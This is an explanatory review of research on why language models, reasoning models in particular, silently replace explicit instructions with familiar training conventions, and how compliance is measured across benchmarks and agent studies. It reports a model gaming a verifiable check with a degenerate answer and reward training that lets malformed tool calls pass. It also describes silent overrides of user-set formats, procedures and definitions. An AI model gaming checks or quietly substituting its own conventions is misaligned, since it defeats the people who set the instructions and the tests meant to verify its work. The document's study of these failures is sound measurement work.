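# Why reasoning models override explicit instructions with familiar conventions, and how to write instructions that hold

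## What does it mean for a model to override an instruction?

Some instructions to a language model state only a goal, while prescriptive instructions specify how to do the task or what form the result should take. A model overrides an instruction when it could comply but does something more familiar instead. The familiar choice is usually a convention, meaning a way of doing the task that was common in the model's training text.

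Suppose a team asks a model to write a changelog, the file that records what changed in each version of a software project. The team wants the oldest entry first, dates that start with the day (17/07/2026), and full sentences without bullets. The model instead puts the newest version first, writes dates in the form 2026-07-17, and uses a bulleted list under each version. It has overridden all three instructions, even though every change it lists is accurate and many programmers would prefer this format to the one the team asked for. If the model doesn't mention this in its reply, it is a silent override.

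The model's file matches a published standard. Keep a Changelog (2026), a style guide for changelogs, says to list the latest version first and write dates as YYYY-MM-DD, the ISO format, and its own changelog lists changes as bullets. Common Changelog, another standard, also requires the latest release at the top. Public code presumably contains many files like this, which makes the model more likely to use this layout before it receives any instruction.

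### Where the conventions come from

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. This mainly teaches it to continue text plausibly, as *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) points out, and doesn't guarantee that it will do what a user asks. In post-training, developers use example answers and rewards for good output to turn the text predictor into an assistant.

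Post-training also adds conventions. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance and three Chinese universities, grew out of its makers' work with annotators, the people who write the example answers. Annotators try to write ideal responses that are correct, readable and in a standard format. Requests for many-sided advice with no bullets, lists or paragraph breaks rarely appear among the examples. *Inverse IFEval* calls the resulting rigidity "cognitive inertia". A more neutral term for the effect of both training stages is the training prior, which is how likely a model is to produce a given output before any instruction about it is taken into account.

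A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate text, called its thinking or chain of thought, before it answers. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an ordinary model as going from instruction to answer, and a reasoning model as going from instruction to thinking to answer. The thinking is also generated text, and every word of the answer depends on it as well as on the instruction. The thinking might restate the instruction "oldest entry first" just before the answer begins, or it might put several hundred words about version numbers between the instruction and the answer.

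The instruction can appear in several places. The developer of an application can put it in the system prompt, which comes before the conversation, and the user can put it in a message. An AI agent is a model that acts through software tools. Its harness, the software that supplies those tools and runs the model's actions, may also load instruction files. Coding agents commonly read a project file named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, and some load a skill file, a reusable set of written instructions, when a task needs it. The team could have put its changelog rules in any of these.

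### Four failures that look like an override

The newest-first file does not by itself show that the model overrode anything. Four other causes could have produced it.

One is inability. A model that can't do a task will fail however the team words the request. Farajidizaji and Raina separate the two by giving a model the same item twice, once with the usual instruction and once with an unusual one: pick a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to a sum. Their Instruction-Following Failure Rate counts only the items that the model got right under the usual instruction:

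$$\text{IFFR} = P(\hat{y}^{\,ns} = y \mid \hat{y}^{\,s} = y)$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, $\hat{y}^{\,s}$ is the model's answer under the standard instruction, and $\hat{y}^{\,ns}$ is its answer under the non-standard one. A high rate means that the model keeps giving the standard answer on items it has shown it can solve. On a set of school reading questions, the rate was 95.72% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model (0.8 billion parameters) and 4.15% for the 27-billion-parameter model. On one set of arithmetic problems, however, the 27-billion model reverted to the usual answer more often than the 9-billion model did. A correct answer under the standard instruction shows that a model can do the ordinary task, but a very small model might still not understand "choose an incorrect option", which could account for some of the 95.72%.

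A model can also lose track of a rule when the prompt contains a lot else. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, added extra tasks to prompts that carried a simple formatting rule. The reasoning model o4-mini followed the rule 86.1% of the time with no extra task and 66.7% of the time with five added arithmetic problems. Compliance rose to 92.6% when the rule was under a prominent heading and repeated in a reminder at the end, but the reminder prompts also dropped the original writing task, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the reminder. Compliance fell most for rules about how to end a response. It hardly fell for bans on commas or particular words, perhaps because those bans apply at every word.

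Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, found failures that can't be explained by models losing track of their constraints. Seven models drafted research proposals under fixed constraints while a simulated user pressed for changes over several turns ("Make it more novel", "Add one more component"). When asked in a side conversation to restate the brief, the models were about 97% accurate. Yet they often restated the constraints correctly and still bent or broke at least one, in anywhere from 7.9% of runs (GPT-5.4) to 93.4% (Llama-3.3-70B), as judged by Claude Opus 4.6. In most of these cases, the model stretched a constraint rather than clearly breaking it. Because the original brief was still in the models' context, their restatements show that they could read it but are little evidence about memory. The failures also aren't clear evidence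 of override by habit, because the user's later messages pushed the models away from the brief.

That pull is a conflict between instructions. A model that obeys one of two incompatible instructions has not overridden the other in the sense meant here. AI developers try to settle such conflicts by ranking instructions, and OpenAI puts the platform's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Models do not always follow the ranking. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites earlier work in which models responded more to cues of authority and expertise than to formal priority. Conflicts can also be hard to spot. Keep a Changelog recommends that every changelog open with a fixed line naming the format the file follows. If the team's existing file has that line, the model has two written instructions to reconcile, and when it lists the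 newest entries first, it may be obeying the file.

Refusal on safety grounds is a special case of the ranking. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* distinguishes a small set of hard rules, which neither developers nor users can change, from a larger set of defaults, which they can. A model that won't help build a bomb is following a hard rule, but one that won't roast a user who asked for it is sticking to a default, which is much closer to an override. The two can be hard to distinguish. On *Inverse IFEval*, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored zero in English on requests for deliberately wrong answers, compared with about 72% on requests for code without comments. The zero could reflect a strong habit of answering correctly or a trained policy against stating falsehoods, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which.

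To find out which of these has happened, rerun the request with one thing changed at a time, and run each version several times because outputs vary. For the changelog:

- Give the model a finished three-entry changelog and ask it only to reverse the order, rewrite the dates and turn the bullets into sentences. If it can't, the problem is inability.
- Put the original request alone in a short prompt. If the model now complies, it was losing track of the rule among everything else.
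- Read everything the harness loads, including the existing file, and take out any other rule about changelogs. If that fixes the output, there was a conflict.
- Check whether the request touches a hard rule. A date format doesn't, but a request for dangerous or abusive content might.
- Ask for the conventional layout under the same conditions. If the model complies almost every time with "newest first" and much less often with "oldest first", familiarity is making the difference.

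A model overrides the instruction if it still puts the newest entry at the top when it is able to comply, the prompt is short, and no other instruction or hard rule applies.

### How to score compliance

All of these comparisons require deciding whether a response complied. A program can do this when the rule is mechanical. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard early example, IFEval. It has 541 prompts covering 25 kinds of checkable constraint, such as a minimum word count, a required closing phrase, output in all capitals or no commas. A short program checks each kind and returns pass or fail.

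Even here, scoring involves choices. If the rule is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the phrase in bold, a plain text match fails a response that any reader would pass. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a loose score alongside the strict one. The loose check removes bold and italic marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these, and passes the response if any version passes. But a response that breaks a word limit may also pass once its first line is removed. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.89% on the strictest count (the share of prompts with every constraint met) and 85.37% on the most lenient (the share of individual constraints met under loose checking). Li and colleagues use the lenient count and Mittal's main results use strict checking, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

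Top scores on IFEval are now close to the maximum. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, measured GPT-5 at 95.9%. They then wrote variants of each prompt, with new wording, an extra harmless constraint or a slightly different number, and required a model to pass all ten versions in a set. GPT-5's score fell by a relative 18.3%, to about 78%.

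A program that checks whether a model followed an instruction tests only what it was written to test. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek V4 Pro a question and required the answer to contain exactly five numbers. The model replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4." This passes the check, but judging models rated it 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same question without the rule. Similarly, a two-line changelog with the older line first would pass a check for order. Pattern matching also can't determine whether 03/04/2026 is day-first or month-first, and "full sentences" is even harder to check.

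For rules like that, researchers use a judging model, which reads the instruction and the response and decides whether the rule was met. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) uses programs to check format and wording and a judge to check meaning, and reports agreement of 0.82 between its judge and human annotators. In *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), judges labelled 653 constraints as met, partly met or not met. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 85.8%, however, and a judge that always answered "met" would have scored 85.0%, because people had marked 555 of the constraints that way. Judges were good at recognising met constraints, weaker on violated ones and weakest on partly met ones, which they tended to label as met. Over five runs, between 3% and 35% of constraints got more than one label, depending on the judge. Many overrides will be partial, so a judge may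 miss them, as with a changelog that has the right order and dates but is still in bullets.

In *SEQUOR* (2026), by contrast, all four candidate judges found violations easier to detect than compliance. The test material probably explains much of the difference. *SEQUOR* used answers that strong models generated to either satisfy or violate a constraint, and a deliberate violation is likely to be blatant. Lee and colleagues used the ordinary mistakes of a small model. Ordinary mistakes are the better guide to how a judge will handle real overrides. In Kruthof's study, human raters found violations in 30 of 109 proposals, and the judges' scores flagged 5 of those 30. Long agent runs are even harder to judge. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that judges struggled to score instruction following when they had to trace every action through a long log. Careful preparation helps. *Inverse IFEval*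 raised its judging accuracy from 88% to 98% by choosing a separate judge for each type of instruction and rewriting the judging prompts, with human-verified scores to check against.

### Two claims about overrides

One claim about the cause is that models which reason before answering treat written procedures as suggestions to weigh against what they learned in training. On this view, the changelog came out newest first because the model considered the team's format during its thinking and settled on the usual one. If so, the same model should override instructions more often with thinking than without, and it should replace the requested format with the conventional one rather than make a random error.

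The other claim is that instructions must forbid the usual convention by name. If so, "Oldest entry first" would be too weak, and the team would have to add a prohibition against newest-first order. Comparing the same instruction with and without the prohibition would test this claim.

The two claims are independent, although people who hold both infer one from the other. A prohibition might help models that don't reason, and reasoning might cause overrides that no prohibition can prevent.

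## How often do models replace a requested format or definition with the usual one?

A model can follow a requested format almost perfectly and still break it by adding something. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, describes a case from Pi, a harness for coding agents. Pi's file-editing tool takes a list of replacements, and each replacement must have exactly two fields: the text to find and the text to put in its place. To change one date in a changelog, a valid replacement would be:

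```json
{
  "oldText": "2026-07-17",
  "newText": "17/07/2026"
}
```

Two of Anthropic's newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, sometimes produced something like this instead:

```json
{
  "oldText": "2026-07-17",
  "newText": "17/07/2026",
  "requireUnique": true
}
```

Pi rejects a call that includes `requireUnique` because its schema, the formal description of what the tool accepts, has no field with that name. The model then has to try again. Ronacher, a software developer, collected more than a dozen invented field names, including `matchCase`, `in_file`, `notes` and `cost`. In the failed calls Ronacher inspected, the two required fields were correct to the byte.

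Asking for an edit in a new conversation never reproduced the fault. It appeared only in some longer sessions, after the model had read files and diagnosed a problem. When Ronacher continued one user's session, Opus 4.8 failed around 20% of the time. Removing the model's earlier thinking from the history halved the failures, and turning on strict mode ended them. Ronacher presumes that in strict mode Anthropic's server rules out any token (a short piece of text) that would break the schema, so the model can only close the bracket after the second field. Anthropic's older models did not show the fault, and neither did the OpenAI coding models that Ronacher tried.

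The 20% failure rate comes from a single session, which Ronacher used because it triggered the fault, so it doesn't show how often edits fail in general. Deleting the thinking from the history halved the rate, which links the failures to thinking. But the deletion also shortened the history, and Ronacher doesn't report a test that deleted the same amount of other text.

Ronacher suspects that Anthropic's training is responsible. Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code, has an edit tool with a flatter format that consists of a file path, an old string, a new string and an optional `replace_all` flag. Ronacher looked through Claude Code's program and found that it accepts alternative field names, silently drops fields it doesn't recognise and retries malformed calls. If Anthropic trains its models by reward in a similar harness, a call with a stray field still completes the edit and earns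 the reward, so nothing teaches the model to leave the field out. The model may also learn that an edit can end with one optional field. Pi's format has no name for that field, so the model makes up a plausible one each time.

This hypothesis would explain why only newer models have the problem, why the names vary so much and why the extra field comes at the end. It doesn't obviously explain why the problem didn't occur in new conversations, since a habit from training should appear there too. Claude Code and the models are closed, and Ronacher couldn't see how Anthropic trains the models, so the hypothesis remains untested.

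The case also fits the definition of an override only loosely. Opus 4.8 kept Pi's field names and added something that neither format contains, rather than switching to Claude Code's format, so a check for the conventional format would have missed the error.

### Instructions added to tasks that a model could already do

*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models as agents in a simulation of 35 services, including Gmail, Slack and Spotify. The agents run errands whose reference solutions take a median of 17 tool calls. Of the 396 public tasks, 196 also include instructions about how to act or how to report back, typically three per task.

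An annotator wrote each of these tasks by starting from an errand that a reference model could complete, then adding instructions until that model failed. The reference model was picked at random from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

In one finished task, the agent has to find an album on the user's phone and send a link to the right group chat. The message must be a numbered list of exactly two items, with the link at the end. The agent must then reply to the user with a single sentence confirming that everything is done, without summarizing what it did. Gemini 3.1 Pro met all of these requirements. GLM 5.2 followed both unusual format rules in a correct message to the group, but then told the user how it had found the album, matched it and sent the link. This looks like an override because agents very often end with a recap.

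Yang and colleagues ran each model three times in each of five harnesses, for a total of 35,280 attempts at the tasks with added instructions. Nearly half failed. In 30.6% of the failures, or about 15% of all attempts, the agent left every service in the right state and passed any check of its final answer, but broke an instruction.

The 30.6% excludes some clear cases, such as GLM 5.2's recap, because they also failed a separate check of the final answer. The share is higher if attempts that failed that check are included. In tasks where the agent can't consult the user, 51.1% of failed attempts left the services in the right state but broke at least one instruction.

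Failure rates are also higher per attempt than per instruction, because an attempt fails if the model breaks any one instruction. A typical task has four separate instructions. If a model breaks each of them 5% of the time, independently, it breaks at least one in $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%, of attempts.

Yang and colleagues sort the requirements into nine kinds. On average, models most often broke those about:

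- what to tell the user and how to format it
- when to ask for clarification and when to go ahead without asking
- which procedures to follow, such as not repeating a tool call whose result the agent already has.

Models differed widely. GPT-6 Astra broke only 1.1% of the requirements about clarification, and Gemini 3.8 Flash broke 3.8% of those about responses. GLM 5.2 did best on procedures but still broke 10.0% of those requirements. But only 16 requirements in the public tasks concern procedures, so a few hard ones could account for much of that rate.

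Response format is therefore among the things models handle worst, but a broken instruction isn't always an override. In another task, the agent has to stop the music before it edits a spreadsheet, then read back the cells it has written. An agent that skips one of these steps may have lost track of it. Other failures may come from conflicting instructions. OpenCode, one of the harnesses, tells some models to ask the user whenever anything is unclear, but the tasks without user replies forbid questions. Conflicts like this can't explain the overall pattern, because the same three kinds had the highest rates in a harness that adds no guidance.

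The failure rates are inflated because annotators kept adding instructions to each task until a reference model failed. The tasks therefore contain many instructions that defeat a strong model and few that models follow easily. Some tasks were also included by chance. When Yang and colleagues reran the same model on the same task in the same harness, the outcome changed in about a fifth of comparisons, so a reference model that failed once might well have passed on the next try. This selection also puts the three reference models at a disadvantage, since each task was included only after at least one of them failed it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this may affect the rankings.

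They also did not run all twelve models on the same errands without the instructions, which would have shown how much difficulty the instructions add. The 30.6% comes from errands that annotators designed to make models fail an instruction, and models would probably fail an ordinary user's instructions less often.

The scoring has a smaller bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether agents had followed the instructions, and Yang and colleagues later reviewed 180 of its decisions. They upheld all 90 passes but overturned 11 of the 90 violations, so the violation rates by kind are probably a little too high.

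### Instructions that reverse training conventions

The added instructions in *MultiVerse* require agents to depart from their default behaviour, whatever its source. *Inverse IFEval*, which first appeared in September 2025, targets the conventions of post-training and reverses them to produce eight kinds of instruction. Its 1,012 questions are half in English and half in Chinese. The table gives an example of each kind, with English scores out of 100 for the 22 models in the 2026 conference version.

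| Kind | Example | Questions | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | A multiple-choice sum whose options are all wrong | 90 | 6 | 32 | 66 |
| Intentional textual flaws | Three sentences with one, two and three typos | 86 | 14 | 59 | 88 |
| Code without comments | A database command with no comments and no text around it | 198 | 62 | 80 | 86 |
| Counter-conventional formatting | Ten pieces of advice with no list and no separate paragraphs | 82 | 16 | 44 | 73 |
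| Deliberately incorrect answers | Ten easy questions, of which exactly five must be right | 186 | 14 | 65 | 94 |
| Instructional induction | How far two runners go on a 400-metre path, given their speeds | 154 | 38 | 52 | 71 |
| Mid-turn instruction modification | A string of requests, each cancelling the one before | 108 | 40 | 61 | 85 |
| Counterfactual answering | A question to answer only from a passage with a false claim in it | 108 | 46 | 73 | 85 |

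OpenAI's o3, at its high setting, had the best overall scores, 75.66 in English and 76.52 in Chinese. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had the lowest English score, 30.43.

The question types closest to the changelog example are counter-conventional formatting and code without comments, but the labels on their scores may be swapped. *Inverse IFEval* lists 41 formatting questions and 99 code questions per language. Each overall score is an average over all 506 questions in one language, and o3's published English average comes out right only if those two counts are reversed, with 99 questions for formatting and 41 for code. The same mismatch appears for GPT-5 and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, so it isn't an error in a single row.

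Either the counts or the score labels are swapped. The labels seem more likely to be the error, because about a fifth of the questions are in computer science, which fits 99 code questions much better than 41. In that case, models do fairly well at avoiding lists and paragraph breaks (a median score of 80) and poorly at writing code under the unusual rules (44). If the labels are right, those two scores are reversed. Either way, the median model lost about a fifth of the marks on one kind of question and more than half on the other.

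Scores vary most between models when the instruction is to give deliberately incorrect answers. The small reasoning model o3-mini scored 94, while GPT-4.1 scored 31 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 33. In the conference version, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 28.7 on these in English. Because that score is above zero, it is less likely that DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained to refuse such requests outright.

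Models sometimes lose marks without overriding an instruction. In a multiple-choice question with no right option, Claude Opus 4 worked out that an empty cup weighs 75 grams, saw that 75 wasn't among the options and chose 45 because it was near the middle. Choosing an option anyway is a habit, since test questions normally have an answer, but nothing in the prompt told the model to do otherwise. Other failures are counting errors, as when Opus 4 was told to put three typos in a sentence and made four.

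The clear overrides look different. ByteDance's Doubao 1.6 had to get only one of five easy questions right, and it answered all five correctly. When gpt-oss-120b had to describe 23 high-protein foods without using bullet points, it wrote a numbered list. (A literal-minded reader could argue that a numbered list has no bullets, but the judge didn't accept this.)

The models could probably have avoided most of these failures. When *Inverse IFEval* drew 32 answers to each question and kept the best, four of the five models it tested scored close to 90 or above. Keeping the best of 32 also keeps any mistakes the judge made in a model's favour, but the gain seems too large to come from those mistakes alone.

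#### Thinking and non-thinking models

Models that think before answering did better overall. The Thinking version of Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 54.2 in English and 70.6 in Chinese, while the Instruct version, which answers directly, scored 40.3 and 43.3. The smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 49.2 and 61.6 with thinking, and 30.4 and 31.4 without.

The advantage varied by question type. In English, the larger Thinking model scored far higher than the Instruct version on deliberately incorrect answers (58.4 to 21.9) and on the questions labelled as formatting (57.9 to 21.7). But it scored lower on instructional induction (40.3 to 46.8), on the questions labelled as code without comments (79.7 to 85.4), and especially on question correction (5.9 to 34.8). Thinking apparently helped the model find an answer more than it helped the model reject the question.

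Tests that switch thinking on and off in the same model are better evidence than comparisons between versions of a model, which can differ in other parts of their training. Doubao 1.6 did best with thinking on in both English and Chinese. In English it did worst with thinking off, and in Chinese it did worst on an automatic setting, in which the model decides whether to think. Claude Opus 4 ranked fifth on the ordinary IFEval and third on *Inverse IFEval* with thinking on, but seventh and tenth with it off.

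These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that reasoning makes models treat instructions as suggestions, at least for instructions about a single answer. *Inverse IFEval* attributes the gain to planning and self-checking, since a model can draft an answer in its thinking and notice that the draft breaks a rule. This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it and instead cites earlier work on other tasks.

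Newer models have improved only slightly on the best of these scores. ByteDance's Seed lab, which helped build the benchmark, lists nine models scoring between 69.3 and 80.9. Even the highest score is well below what models reached in 2025 with 32 attempts at each question.

### Definitions that the prompt changes

In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 short digital logic problems, some of which redefine a familiar symbol or component. They use "semantic override" for an answer that relies on the usual meaning despite the new definition.

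In ordinary Boolean algebra, where every variable is 0 or 1, $AB$ means "A and B", $A + B$ means "A or B", and $A'$ means "not A". One problem redefines $AB$ to mean $A + B$ and then asks for the simplest form of $AB + A'B$. Under the usual rules, the answer is $B$:

$$AB + A'B = (A + A')B = 1 \cdot B = B$$

Under the new definition, $AB$ becomes $A + B$ and $A'B$ becomes $A' + B$, so the answer is 1:

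$$AB + A'B = (A + B) + (A' + B) = (A + A') + B = 1 + B = 1$$

ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both answered $B$, while Claude Haiku 4.5 applied the new definition. Haiku failed on a different problem, which defined a NAND gate as one that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, as an AND gate normally does. It used the standard NAND table instead, but it rejected the given definition openly, so the user at least had a chance to object.

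The study by Thota and colleagues is too small to give a reliable rate. Judging by the percentages, only seven of its 30 problems are in the group that redefines something. Each model answered each problem once, and two models got six of the seven right while the third got five. Thota and colleagues call semantic override the most common type of error, but they base this on one or two errors per model. Their totals are also inconsistent. Gemini 3 Pro's 80% accuracy means six errors, but their list of failures marks eight of its answers as wrong.

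One problem on the same list shows a different kind of default. It gives a circuit's reset signal as 1 but doesn't specify whether 1 means "reset" or "don't reset". All three models assumed the usual convention, that 1 means reset, without mentioning the alternative. The convention filled a gap rather than replacing an instruction, much as a model uses a stock style when someone requests a web page without describing the design. The two are easy to confuse from the output alone. Adding the missing information fixes a gap, but a semantic override happens even though the prompt already includes that information.

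### What the rates mean for ordinary use

Each of these sources uses material chosen because models fail on it. Ronacher used a session that triggered the fault, annotators for *MultiVerse* added instructions until a model broke one, and the other two studies consist of tests designed to make models fail. The results show that strong models still override instructions they are able to follow. They also allow comparisons between models or kinds of instruction within a study, but not an estimate of how likely a model is to ignore a changelog rule such as "oldest entry first". *Inverse IFEval* similarly compares its own questions to an IQ test, whose problems rarely come up in daily life but may still measure something general.

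Models score higher on tests of more ordinary constraints, though the scores depend on the exact prompt. In the study by Dong and colleagues, the best open-weight model met the constraints on 92.1% of IFEval prompts. It passed all four versions of a prompt 88.9% of the time when only the wording varied, and 80.0% of the time when the versions added a harmless extra constraint. It passed all ten versions of a mixed set 71.0% of the time. So an instruction that works when a team tests it could fail after they add an unrelated rule. Language can matter too, as the Qwen3-235B Thinking model scored 16 points higher in Chinese than in English on *Inverse IFEval*.

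Benchmarks can also miss failures that occur in practice. Pi's invented fields never appeared in a new conversation, which is what most format tests use. An agent would also pass a format check if it formatted a business document correctly but silently changed a figure in it.

A team that needs the failure rate for its own instruction will have to measure it with the real prompt and, for an agent, a realistic history. A few clean runs aren't enough, because a model that fails 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without a failure.

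## Do models follow a prescribed procedure, or use the one they know?

A prescriptive instruction can also specify how a model does a task. The changelog team might tell an agent to open every merged change and read the code before describing it. The agent could instead summarize the one-line titles developers gave their changes, which is how people often write changelogs. If the titles are accurate, both methods produce much the same file, so the team can't tell from it which one the agent used.

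Researchers have two main ways around this. They can write problems for which the usual method gives a wrong answer, so the answer shows which method the model used, or they can read the model's reasoning or an agent's log of actions to see what it did.

### Problems that the usual method gets wrong

A classic puzzle starts with one pair of newborn rabbits. Each pair takes a month to mature and then produces a new pair every month, and no rabbit dies. The number of pairs in month $n$ is the number in the month before, plus one new pair for every pair that was alive two months before:

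$$F_n = F_{n-1} + F_{n-2}$$

This gives the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, reaching 144 pairs in the twelfth month.

In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) changed Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle by making the rabbits permanently infertile. Without births, $F_n = F_{n-1} + F_{n-2}$ loses its second term and becomes $F_n = F_{n-1}$, so there is still one pair in the twelfth month. A model that answered directly got this right, but a reasoning model dismissed the literal meaning of "permanently infertile" as trivial, took it to mean "temporarily infertile", and solved the original puzzle. Newborn rabbits in the original are temporarily infertile, so this reading restores the $F_{n-2}$ term.

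Jang and colleagues use the term "reasoning rigidity" for cases where a model understands a condition but overrides it in favour of a familiar solution. They assembled 164 problems to test for it. Eighty are puzzles that vary ten classic ideas. One, for example, asks for three gallons of water when one of the jugs holds exactly three gallons. The other 84 are altered maths problems, 34 from the American contest AIME and 50 from the hardest level of MATH500, a standard test set. For the maths problems, GPT-4o mini proposed five altered versions of each original, o4-mini filtered out the invalid and unsolvable ones, and a person checked the rest.

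Many of the alterations change a fact and let the model choose the method, but an alteration can also prescribe a step. For example, Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for the largest integer below $(\sqrt{7}+\sqrt{5})^6$ and specified that each square root must be rounded down first. With that step, the expression becomes $(2+2)^6 = 4096$, so the answer is 4095. A model that skips the step and uses the standard solution gets 13,535.

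Jang and colleagues compared seven sets of models with and without reasoning training. In four of the sets, the same model ran with thinking off and then on. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | AIME, off | AIME, on | MATH500, off | MATH500, on | Puzzles, off | Puzzles, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 43.4 | 29.6 | 47.1 | 30.6 | 67.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 42.7 | 20.8 | 53.5 | 23.3 | 64.5 | 38.0 |
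| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.2 | 46.1 | 49.8 | 48.0 | 65.9 | 65.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.7 | 46.7 | 36.0 | 32.0 | 73.3 | 52.8 |

Accuracy was lower with thinking on in all twelve comparisons, but the differences for Gemini, and for Claude on maths, are within the margins of error. The two Qwen3 models lost up to 30 points. In one of the pairs of separate models, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 38.4% on the puzzles, compared with 30.2% for its relative Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. So the effect depends heavily on the model. In *Inverse IFEval*, by contrast, thinking mostly helped models follow unusual instructions about an answer.

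To check whether wrong answers came from misreading the problem, Jang and colleagues had a judging model decide whether any part of the first 15 paragraphs of each response resembled the correct solution. With thinking on, 96.3% of Qwen3-32B's responses to the puzzles passed this check, but 61.7% of those still ended in a wrong answer. The model usually had part of the right solution early on and then abandoned it. Misreading probably explains some of the errors on the altered AIME problems, where only 76.8% of its responses passed with thinking on, compared with 90.8% with thinking off.

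They also measured how far the thinking drifted towards the old solution. They turned each paragraph into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with the embeddings of two reference solutions, one to the original problem and one to the altered problem. The contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs that are closer to the original solution:

$$S = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p} \mathbf{1}\left[\cos(r_i, r_{\text{orig}}) > \cos(r_i, r_{\text{mod}})\right]$$

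$p$ is the number of paragraphs, $r_i$ is the embedding of paragraph $i$, and the bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Accuracy changed little until the ratio reached about 40%, then fell sharply. In responses that ended in a wrong answer, contamination grew as the thinking went on. The measure is crude because a paragraph that considers the old solution and rejects it may also count as contaminated.

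From the thinking, Jang and colleagues identified three patterns:

- In interpretation overload, the model tries out several readings of a plain condition instead of accepting the obvious one. The infertile rabbits seem to fit here.
- In input distrust, the model assumes that the prompt contains a typo or a translation error. One puzzle stated that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs. A model took the statement for a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway.
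- In partial instruction attention, the model acts on one part of the prompt, often the last or most noticeable part, and neglects the rest.

They then wrote three hints based on these patterns, which told the model that the problem had no typos and that it had to follow the instructions as given. The best hint raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to 42.7%, about what it scored with thinking off. The other two raised it to 37.5% and 36.0%, but those gains are within the margins of error.

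The maths scores are less reliable than they look, because some of the reference answers are wrong. Of the six altered maths problems in the paper's appendix, three are faulty. One asks for every $x$ that satisfies

$$\frac{x^2+2x+1}{x^2-1} = 2$$

and gives the answers 3 and −1, but the fraction is undefined at −1. Another asks for the smallest positive value of $(abc-def)/(ghi)$, where the letters are the digits 1 to 9 and the first six are consecutive. It gives 1/36, but $(1\cdot5\cdot6 - 2\cdot3\cdot4)/(7\cdot8\cdot9)$ is 1/84. The last asks for a minimum that doesn't exist. A model that solves such a problem correctly loses the mark, and thinking may make that more likely.

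The puzzles have more obvious answers than the maths problems, so their scores are probably more trustworthy. But the 80 puzzles are variations on ten ideas, so they amount to far fewer than 80 independent tests.

Models also apply familiar solutions when they don't think first. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 popular riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the riddle can be read literally. Nine models with thinking off solved 84.9% of the originals but 50.7% of the altered riddles, while 100 human participants solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered riddles.

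About nine in ten of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually noticed that there wasn't one, while every other model looked for one in more than a third of its responses. Models also did worse on an altered riddle when they could recite more of the original from memory, which suggests that familiarity caused many of the errors.

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) found the same behavior in scientific work. The researchers changed one condition in each problem so that the standard method no longer applied, and calculated in advance the wrong answer that method would give. In the clearest case, seven of nine model configurations gave exactly that answer. Random errors would be very unlikely to match it, so this is good evidence that the models used the standard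 method. The models did worst on problems near the limit of a method's valid range, solving 42% of them.

### Instructions to use a particular kind of reasoning

In most of these tests, the model has to work out that the usual method won't work. In *Compliance versus Sensibility*, Tan, Valentino and colleagues (2026) instead told models which kind of reasoning to use. Deduction applies a general rule to a case, induction infers a rule from several cases, and abduction looks for the likeliest explanation of an observation. The researchers took questions that suit one of these, such as whether a claim follows from a list of premises (deduction) or what number comes next in a sequence (induction). They then prompted eight models to answer each question with each of the three, including the two that didn't suit it.

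A judging model, usually GPT-5.1, classified each response by the kind of reasoning it used. Its classifications matched those of human annotators on 89% of a test sample. Across all responses, 43.5% used the suitable kind of reasoning despite an instruction to use another, 18.6% followed an instruction to use an unsuitable kind, and 5.7% used neither the suitable kind nor the instructed one.

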